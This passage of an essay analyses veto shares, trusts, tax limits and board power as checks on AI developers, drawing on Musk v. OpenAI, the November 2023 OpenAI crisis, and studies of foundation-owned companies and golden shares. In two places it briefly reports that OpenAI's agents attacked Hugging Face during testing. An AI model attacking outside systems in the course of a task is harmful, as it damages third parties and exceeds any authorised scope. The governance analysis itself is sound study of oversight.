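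OpenAI also argued that Musk had made an ordinary gift for its general purposes, which does not create a trust. A gift for a specific purpose, such as medical research, can create one. Musk said he had given on the conditions that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit and be open source. The judge found enough evidence on both sides to leave the question for trial. She added that a donor's purpose can be specific even if it matches what the charity already does.

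The trial did not answer that question. On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it stopped at the first question on its verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The jury thought he knew about OpenAI's conduct before 5 August 2021, three years before he filed (Swift and Miller, 2026, *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial*). The verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it and said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*).

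The ruling on standing therefore survives, but it is one trial judge's view, and other courts can decline to follow it. Musk asked her to enter a final judgment on these claims so that he could appeal without waiting for the rest of the case. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary that follows the case into August, reports that she had not yet done so and he had not appealed.

The time limit is a serious problem for donors because a charity can change gradually. A donor may have little to complain about after the first small step, and may be too late to sue by the time a large one comes. OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019 and moved nearly all its staff and intellectual property there. Musk argued that OpenAI had hidden the scale of the change from him, but the jury decided that he had known enough to sue earlier. California's Attorney General has more time, because state law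 gives him ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust.

Musk's side had to rely heavily on old emails. A future donor could avoid much of this argument with a gift agreement that states the conditions, gives the donor a right to sue, and requires the charity to report changes.

### The tax limit on private foundations

Federal tax law can also restrict a charity that wants to hold votes in an AI developer. Section 4943 of the Internal Revenue Code limits how much of a business a private foundation can own. Congress passed it in 1969, partly because wealthy families were using foundations to keep control of their companies.

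A private foundation and its insiders, such as large donors, their families and the foundation's managers, may together hold up to 20% of a company's voting stock. If a founder who endowed the foundation holds 12%, the foundation can hold up to 8%. The limit rises to 35% if someone unconnected with the foundation effectively controls the company. A private foundation with 26% of the votes, the blocking minority used in earlier examples, would therefore normally exceed the limit.

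The tax on the excess starts at 10% of its value and rises to 200% if the foundation still doesn't sell. A foundation that receives the shares as a gift has five years to sell the excess, and the tax authority can allow another five.

The main limit is on votes, which the Treasury's regulations measure by the power to elect directors. For example, if a foundation owns a fifth of a class of shares that elects three of eight directors, the class has 37.5% of the voting power and the foundation has 7.5%. Under the regulations, a supermajority requirement for charter changes does not alter this calculation.

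A share that carries only veto rights therefore seems to count as having no votes, because it carries no right to elect directors. A private foundation could hold one that blocked every merger and model release, if it stayed within the rules for non-voting stock. Those rules can stop a foundation from owning non-voting shares when its insiders hold too many of the votes, but a separate exception covers holdings of no more than 2% of both the votes and the total value. A single share with little or no economic value should qualify.

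Appointment rights are treated differently. A share like the one Anthropic's trust holds, which elects four of seven directors, would count as 57.1% of the votes. OpenAI's Class N stock, which elects the whole board, would count as 100%. An ordinary private foundation could not hold either kind of stock for long.

Section 4943 does not bind most public charities, which draw their support from a broader group or meet another legal test. It does bind donor-advised funds and some charities that exist to support others. The OpenAI Foundation appears to be a public charity. Not For Private Gain contrasts the $1 billion the Foundation planned to spend in a year with what a private foundation would have to pay out, which is 5% of its assets, or about $10 billion on a stake worth $200 billion. If the Foundation became a private foundation, its control of the company's board would become a tax problem.

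Anthropic's trust is probably outside the limit too. A trust that is not tax-exempt can fall under the private foundation rules if it is wholly charitable and someone has claimed a tax deduction for giving to it, but there is no public sign that anyone has claimed one for giving to Anthropic's trust.

There are exceptions for businesses closely related to a foundation's charitable work, for investments made mainly to advance that work, and for companies with almost entirely passive income. In 2018 Congress added another, which suited the food company Newman's Own. It lets a foundation own all of a company's voting stock if the foundation did not buy the stock, all the company's profits go to charity, and the company is run independently of the donor's family. Most members of the foundation's board must also have no seat on the company's board. An AI developer with outside investors could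 not meet these conditions, because it could not promise all its profits to charity.

### How a right can end without a breach

A holder can lose a right without anyone breaking a rule. It may give the right up, or the other stockholders may have enough votes to remove it.

| Route | Who has to agree | What would protect the right |
|---|---|---|
| Waiver | The holder | A rule that waivers must be in writing, with notice to an outside enforcer |
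| Surrender of the share | The holder, and the company's board if the company takes the share back | A ban in the trust agreement or the charity's own charter |
| Merger | The board and a majority of the outstanding stock | A separate consent right that covers mergers |
| Move to another state | The board and a majority of the outstanding voting stock | A separate consent right that covers conversions |

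A waiver needs no stockholder vote, and the public may never hear of it. A trust can also waive a right without meaning to. If it knowingly lets a company release several models without the required consent, the company may argue that the trust has given up the right. A clause that requires signed waivers makes this argument harder to win, though Delaware courts sometimes find that the parties have waived that clause too.

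The holder of a veto share can usually surrender it with only a decision by its own board or trustees. A charity that gave up valuable control for nothing could be misusing its assets, which would allow the Attorney General to intervene. At a non-charitable trust, the enforcer would be responsible for intervening.

A merger can cancel a veto share and pay its holder a small sum, unless the charter gives the share a vote on the merger. A contractual veto is better protected, because under section 259 the surviving company takes over the old company's obligations. A parent company that already owns at least 90% of the voting stock can often complete the merger without any stockholder vote.

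Delaware corporations can now move to another state more easily. Until August 2022, a corporation needed the consent of every stockholder to convert directly into a company elsewhere, so the holder of a single non-voting share could block the conversion. Companies could avoid this rule by merging into a new subsidiary in the other state. A direct conversion now needs only a majority of the outstanding voting stock, and a veto that mentions only mergers might not cover it. In 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court also made such moves harder to challenge when it applied a deferential standard to the travel company Tripadvisor's plan to move to Nevada, which had passed because of its controlling stockholder's votes.

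If a company reincorporates in another state, that state's law decides what the holder's rights mean and who can sue over them. Texas, for example, lets a listed company set a minimum shareholding, as high as 3% of its shares, for stockholders to sue on its behalf. At a developer worth $1 trillion, a 3% minimum would be $30 billion of stock, compared with the $2 million that Delaware requires for a suit over a listed PBC's balancing duty.

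## Whether a veto changes what an AI developer does

A legally secure right may still make no difference to how a company behaves. The argument that a veto makes an AI developer safer depends on six claims:

1. The developer's mission and its profits will sometimes conflict.
2. The conflict will surface in a decision that the veto covers.
3. The holder will learn of the decision in time.
4. The holder will be willing to refuse.
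5. The refusal will stick.
6. Stopping one company will reduce harm.

A weakness in any of the six claims weakens the whole argument. If each claim has an 80% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are true, the chance that all six are true is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. These figures are only illustrative, and they leave out deterrence. Managers who expect a refusal may drop a plan before the veto holder sees it, as some potential buyers of The Economist's shares seem to have done. Strengthening the weaker claims can help most, because raising one claim from 40% to 80% doubles the chance that all six are true, while raising one from 80% to 90% increases it by only an eighth.

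### Would a careful company need a veto?

Even without a veto, a developer that looks after its long-term profits has reasons to be careful, because it will lose customers and face lawsuits if its model causes a disaster. Much safety work also has commercial value, since customers don't want to pay for a model that deletes their files.

Stockholders can't lose more than the company is worth. Suppose a release would earn $3 billion but has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $5 trillion of damage, and the company is worth $1 trillion. The stockholders' expected loss is $1 billion, so they gain $2 billion on average by going ahead. The expected damage to everyone is $5 billion, which is more than the release would earn. When the possible harm is much larger than the company's value, stockholders can therefore gain from a release that is bad for the public, even if they are patient and well informed.

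### Will the holder see the decision coming?

A veto over releases applies only when a release is proposed, but a company can become careless gradually, through its budgets, its hiring and the time it allows for tests. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before anyone had proposed a release. The directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 also had no single decision to object to. One of them, Helen Toner, testified at the Musk trial about "a pattern of behavior" that involved his honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight, with "no one single cause" (Fortune, 2026).

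No list of decisions would catch a gradual decline like that. The best reply is that the company usually has to make a listed decision eventually, because it makes money from a model by releasing it. The veto holder can then ask how the company tested the model and block the release until the answers are good enough. This works less well for models that the company uses only internally.

A veto holder can block a release only if it knows about the release beforehand. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and more than 100 million people signed up within two months. Toner, who was on the board that controlled the company, learned of the launch from screenshots on Twitter, according to Robertson and Lopatto's (2026) coverage of the trial for The Verge. She said this didn't surprise her because she was used to the board not being well informed.

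Inaccurate information can be worse than none. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey, says that in the same winter Altman told the board that a safety committee OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

A formal consent right is better than general oversight here, because the company can't lawfully act until it has asked. If incomplete notice doesn't count as notice, managers also have a reason to answer fully. But the holder of the right still needs a way to find out whether an answer was false.

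### Will the holder refuse?

Refusing a release has immediate, visible downsides, but the harm it prevents is uncertain and may never become visible. If the veto holder refuses and nothing bad happens, the managers can say that the model was safe all along. The Reuters trustees had a strong veto but approved the takeover it was meant to prevent.

Even people with serious doubts may wait a long time to act on them. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the board acted.

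OpenAI's safety committee asked for delays in 2026 and got them. Asking for two more weeks of tests burdens the company little and doesn't accuse anyone, so veto holders will probably do it much more readily than they will refuse outright. Most of a veto's benefit might come from such requests. The 2026 delays don't show what a holder would do about a model that no amount of extra testing could make safe.

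### Five days in November 2023

The best-known attempt by a mission-bound body to overrule an AI developer's management took place at OpenAI. At the time, the nonprofit controlled the whole organisation, and its board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, who was also a director. The four were Sutskever, Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman but kept him as president, and he quit the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Fan and Nguyen report Brockman's claim that no other manager had known in advance.

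By Saturday, investors and employees were pressing for Altman's return, and the board was reportedly considering it. Microsoft's leaders were still guessing at why the board had removed him. *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) reproduces a message that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, sent to colleagues on Sunday morning. Scott wrote that "our best understanding" was that Sutskever had been increasingly at odds with Altman. Later that day the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch.

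On Monday, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory there. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. The signers said Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone.

OpenAI announced an agreement in principle late on Tuesday, and Altman and Brockman returned on Wednesday. Neither got a board seat at first. D'Angelo stayed on the board, and Bret Taylor and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers joined him. The other three directors who had dismissed Altman left.

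OpenAI's board gave way because employees threatened to leave, which would have left it in control of an organisation with almost no staff. No court or stockholder vote overruled it. The employees could threaten to leave because Microsoft was ready to hire them all, and Microsoft could make that offer because it already had the computers and a licence to much of OpenAI's technology.

Many employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. It went ahead after Altman returned. Nobody can say how many people signed the letter for the money, out of loyalty, or because they thought the board had behaved badly. The letter accused the directors of lacking competence, and the directors had given the staff very little explanation for the dismissal.

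Sutskever and Murati signed the letter even though they shared the board's concerns. Sutskever had written a memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". According to Fortune, he testified that he signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Murati's name came first on the letter, though Robertson and Lopatto note that her testimony about Altman resembled Toner's. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, thinks Murati's own records mostly confuse her story. But Sutskever and Murati both evidently came to see the dismissal as a greater danger to OpenAI than Altman was.

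### What the crisis says about narrower vetoes

The power to dismiss a leader works only if the people who remain will accept a new one. This condition is hard to meet at an AI developer, because a few hundred researchers can take most of the company's value to a competitor. This limit applies quite directly to Anthropic's trust, whose strongest power is to choose directors who could dismiss the chief executive.

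The OpenAI board's attempt to remove Sam Altman applies less directly to a veto over a release. If the board had refused to release one model, Altman would still have been chief executive, and the share sale could have continued. Employees who would resign over the loss of a leader may well put up with a two-month delay. The board would also not have needed a successor or a new strategy, since the company would have carried on with its existing products.

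The crisis also did not test how staff would react to a safety decision. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI announced in March 2024 that the firm had attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety. Toner's testimony is broadly consistent with this, although a board that cannot trust its chief executive also cannot rely on what he tells it about safety.

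A release veto might not have held, though. Fan and Nguyen note that the employees who signed the letter rejected the argument that OpenAI was moving too fast to consider safety properly. Employees with that view could threaten to leave over a third or fourth refusal, especially just before a share sale. A veto holder who explains each refusal and already has the research staff's respect is in a better position than the 2023 board was.

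### Does stopping one company help?

Even if the veto stands, a competitor may release a similar model soon afterwards. If that competitor is less careful, the veto may have put it in the lead.

How much harm a veto prevents depends on where the harm comes from. If a company's own tests are dangerous, as in the Hugging Face attack, stopping them prevents the harm whatever its competitors do. If the danger comes from criminals using a model's abilities, one company's refusal to release the model only delays the harm. A company that is three months ahead of its competitors can delay it by at most three months, even if it holds the model back for a year.

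A three-month delay may still be valuable if people use it, for example to repair software that the model could break into. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos, on which its trust reportedly advised, allowed some preparation of this kind. A company can also delay briefly without losing its position. OpenAI, for example, raised money two months after pausing training in September 2026. A refusal that lasts years while competitors continue is much harder to defend, unless it persuades them or their governments to stop too.

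### Evidence from companies owned by foundations

The AI cases are too few to show how often mission-bound control changes a company. Researchers have much more data on Danish companies owned by industrial foundations, which are independent nonprofit bodies whose main aim is usually to preserve a business. *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) followed 394 such companies from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with about 50,000 others a year, excluding financial companies and very small ones.

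| Measure | Foundation-owned | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of employees | 817 | 38 |
| Equity as a share of assets | 52% | 42% |
| Closed, or absorbed by another company | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| Estimated chance of surviving past 40 years | 30% | 10% |
| Score on an index of long-term behaviour, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

Foundation-owned companies borrow less, so a bad year is less likely to ruin them. Part of the difference in borrowing comes from the kinds of company in each group. After controlling for size, profits and industry, Thomsen and colleagues found that foundation-owned companies had 11 percentage points more equity than other companies, 8 points more than other large ones, and 6 points more than family-owned ones. The difference in closures disappeared when they compared foundation-owned companies with family-owned ones.

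The survival figures need careful reading because founders often set up a foundation about 30 years into a company's life, after the companies that fail early have already gone. But even among companies that reached the age of 30, about 80% of those not owned by foundations were gone by 60, compared with 30% of the foundation-owned ones. Foundation ownership may not have caused this gap, because founders with a cautious, long-term outlook are probably more likely to choose it.

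Foundation-owned companies generally replaced managers less often than other companies did, but they reacted more sharply to a loss. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who worries that trustees with no financial stake will not confront a failing executive.

Thomsen's earlier work on Danish companies between 1982 and 1992, and a study of German companies by Herrmann and Franke, found that foundation-owned companies were no less profitable than others and perhaps slightly more profitable. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* summarizes a study of 28 countries and was written by one of that study's two authors. It reports that foundation-owned companies scored 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points higher on environmental, social and governance ratings while staying financially competitive. These ratings partly reward disclosure, so they are only a rough guide to what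 companies do.

### Evidence from golden shares

Golden shares are closer to a pure veto, though governments hold them. *Reluctant privatization* (Bortolotti and Faccio, 2006) matched 141 privatised companies in developed economies with private companies of similar industry, country and size where possible. It then compared the ratio of stock market value to book value of equity between the two companies in each pair from 1996 to 2000.

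The privatised companies were worth less than their matches, but the average gap in this ratio narrowed from 1.38 in 1997 to 0.61 in 2000. Once the researchers controlled for size, debt and other differences, golden shares had no significant effect on value. Companies with larger government stakes tended to be worth more, probably because investors expected governments to rescue them. About 14% of the companies that remained under government control received a bailout, compared with 6.5% of the rest.

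The evidence is mixed, however. Oxera's *Special rights of public authorities in privatised EU companies* (2018) cites a study that found golden shares hurt performance because the state kept some control and nobody knew when it would use its powers. Bortolotti and Faccio's finding comes from a working paper, and the article they later published from the same data is about who keeps control, not value.

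Oxera describes stopping hostile takeovers as a prominent motive for special rights that restrict investment. It is difficult to measure whether these rights succeed, because a deterred bidder never makes a bid. BAA was sold to a Spanish-led group three years after the UK lost its case over the golden share, which is consistent with the share having deterred buyers, though one sale doesn't prove it.

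### How far an AI developer resembles these companies

The biggest difference between Anthropic and a careful Danish manufacturer is financing. Thomsen and colleagues warn that foundation ownership suits companies with enough equity and cash flow to fund much of their own growth. Anthropic's computing commitments are far too large for it to fund itself that way. Special shares protect the holder's votes from dilution, but a new investor can still withhold money if it dislikes how the holder uses those votes.

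Danish foundations also have different aims from a body that guards an AI mission. A foundation usually wants its company to survive, so survival is a fair measure of its success. A body that guards an AI mission may have to put the company at risk, which would count as failure by that measure. The golden shares mostly protected the ownership of utilities, airlines and oil companies, which make decisions slowly. None of this research measures whether a veto holder can stop a profitable product in time. It does suggest that an owner with a purpose need not ruin a company, which removes one common objection to giving such a body power.

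### Designing the holder

Governments have tried both narrow and broad lists of decisions subject to veto. *Government Control of Privatized Firms* (Bortolotti and Faccio, 2008) describes the basic British special share, used at British Aerospace among others, which mainly protected a 15% limit on any investor's votes. At the French electronics company Thomson-CSF, the state's representative could veto any board resolution, and some Turkish golden shares involved the government in everyday management. A narrow list is better for an AI developer because investors can price it and the holder can learn to do a few things well. However, it can miss a pattern of behaviour like the one that troubled OpenAI's board in 2023. A broad right to information can cover much of that gap by letting the holder examine everything the company does, even if it can block only a few decisions.

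Tying a veto to a fixed trigger, such as a score on a test of hacking ability, protects the veto holder from pressure because nobody has to accuse the managers of anything. But a fixed trigger goes out of date and gives the company an incentive to score just below it. A holder who relies on judgment can adapt, but is easier to lobby. The two approaches work best in sequence. A test result stops the release automatically, and the company must then persuade the holder to lift the stop.

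In 2023 OpenAI's board depended for much of its information on Sutskever and Murati, who worked for Altman and later sided with him against the board. A veto holder needs technical staff who don't report to the chief executive, and those staff need direct access to models before release so that they can run their own tests. Employees also need a private way to reach the veto holder. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to give certain staff an anonymous channel for reporting serious risks, and a company could agree to copy those reports to the veto holder.

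Veto holders who own the company's stock lose money when they refuse, so fixed pay from an endowment is safer. A short term that colleagues can renew, like the one-year terms of Anthropic's trustees, gives each member a reason to avoid conflict with those colleagues. Members of the European Central Bank's executive board serve eight years and can't be reappointed, so they don't have that incentive. Eight years is a long time to keep a technical adviser in a field that changes this fast, so five or six might suit an AI developer better. The terms should end in different years, and members should have to wait before they take a job with the company or its suppliers.

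If a veto holder's silence counts as refusal, the company has a strong reason to give the holder good information and enough staff. But an overworked holder will then delay harmless products, and managers will use each delay as an argument for abolishing the veto. If silence counts as consent, the company can send the holder 2,000 pages on the Friday before a holiday and wait for the deadline to pass. A sensible rule would treat silence as refusal for models above a danger threshold and as consent for minor updates to models the holder has already approved. In both cases, the deadline should start only once the holder has a complete file.

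### Can private governance carry the load?

Some legal scholars think no design will be good enough. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, argued in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), soon after the OpenAI crisis, that unusual corporate structures can't be relied on to restrain the profit motive. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales had earlier described an "amoral drift", in which takeovers push a company towards profit even if most of its stockholders also care about other things. A veto over mergers can block a takeover, but the pressure at OpenAI came from employees and a commercial partner, and a charter can't forbid employees to resign.

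Fan and Nguyen raise a different worry, that companies which write a public purpose into their structure may neglect ordinary good governance. They call the new structures "conflict-laden". They want the law to require a safety committee, which would still be a private body but wouldn't depend on the founders' goodwill for its existence.

A private veto holder lacks an elected government's claim to decide which risks the public should bear. It also can't bind other companies, so it is a poor way to restrain an industry-wide race.

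Defenders of private vetoes can accept most of this and still support them. A legislature may take years to regulate a danger that a committee inside the company can spot quickly. Regulators also need someone inside the company who can tell them what to ask about. The objection is strongest when a company offers its veto as a reason not to regulate, because the public would then depend entirely on a safeguard that the company's staff, suppliers and investors may be able to overcome.

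Regulation could also make a safety committee's refusal harder to override. A statute might forbid a developer to release a model that its own safety committee has rejected, unless a regulator agrees. Employees and investors would then gain little by forcing the committee out, and competitors would face the same rule. But a company whose committee's refusals were legally binding would have a strong reason to appoint people who never refuse, so the statute would also have to specify who chooses the members.
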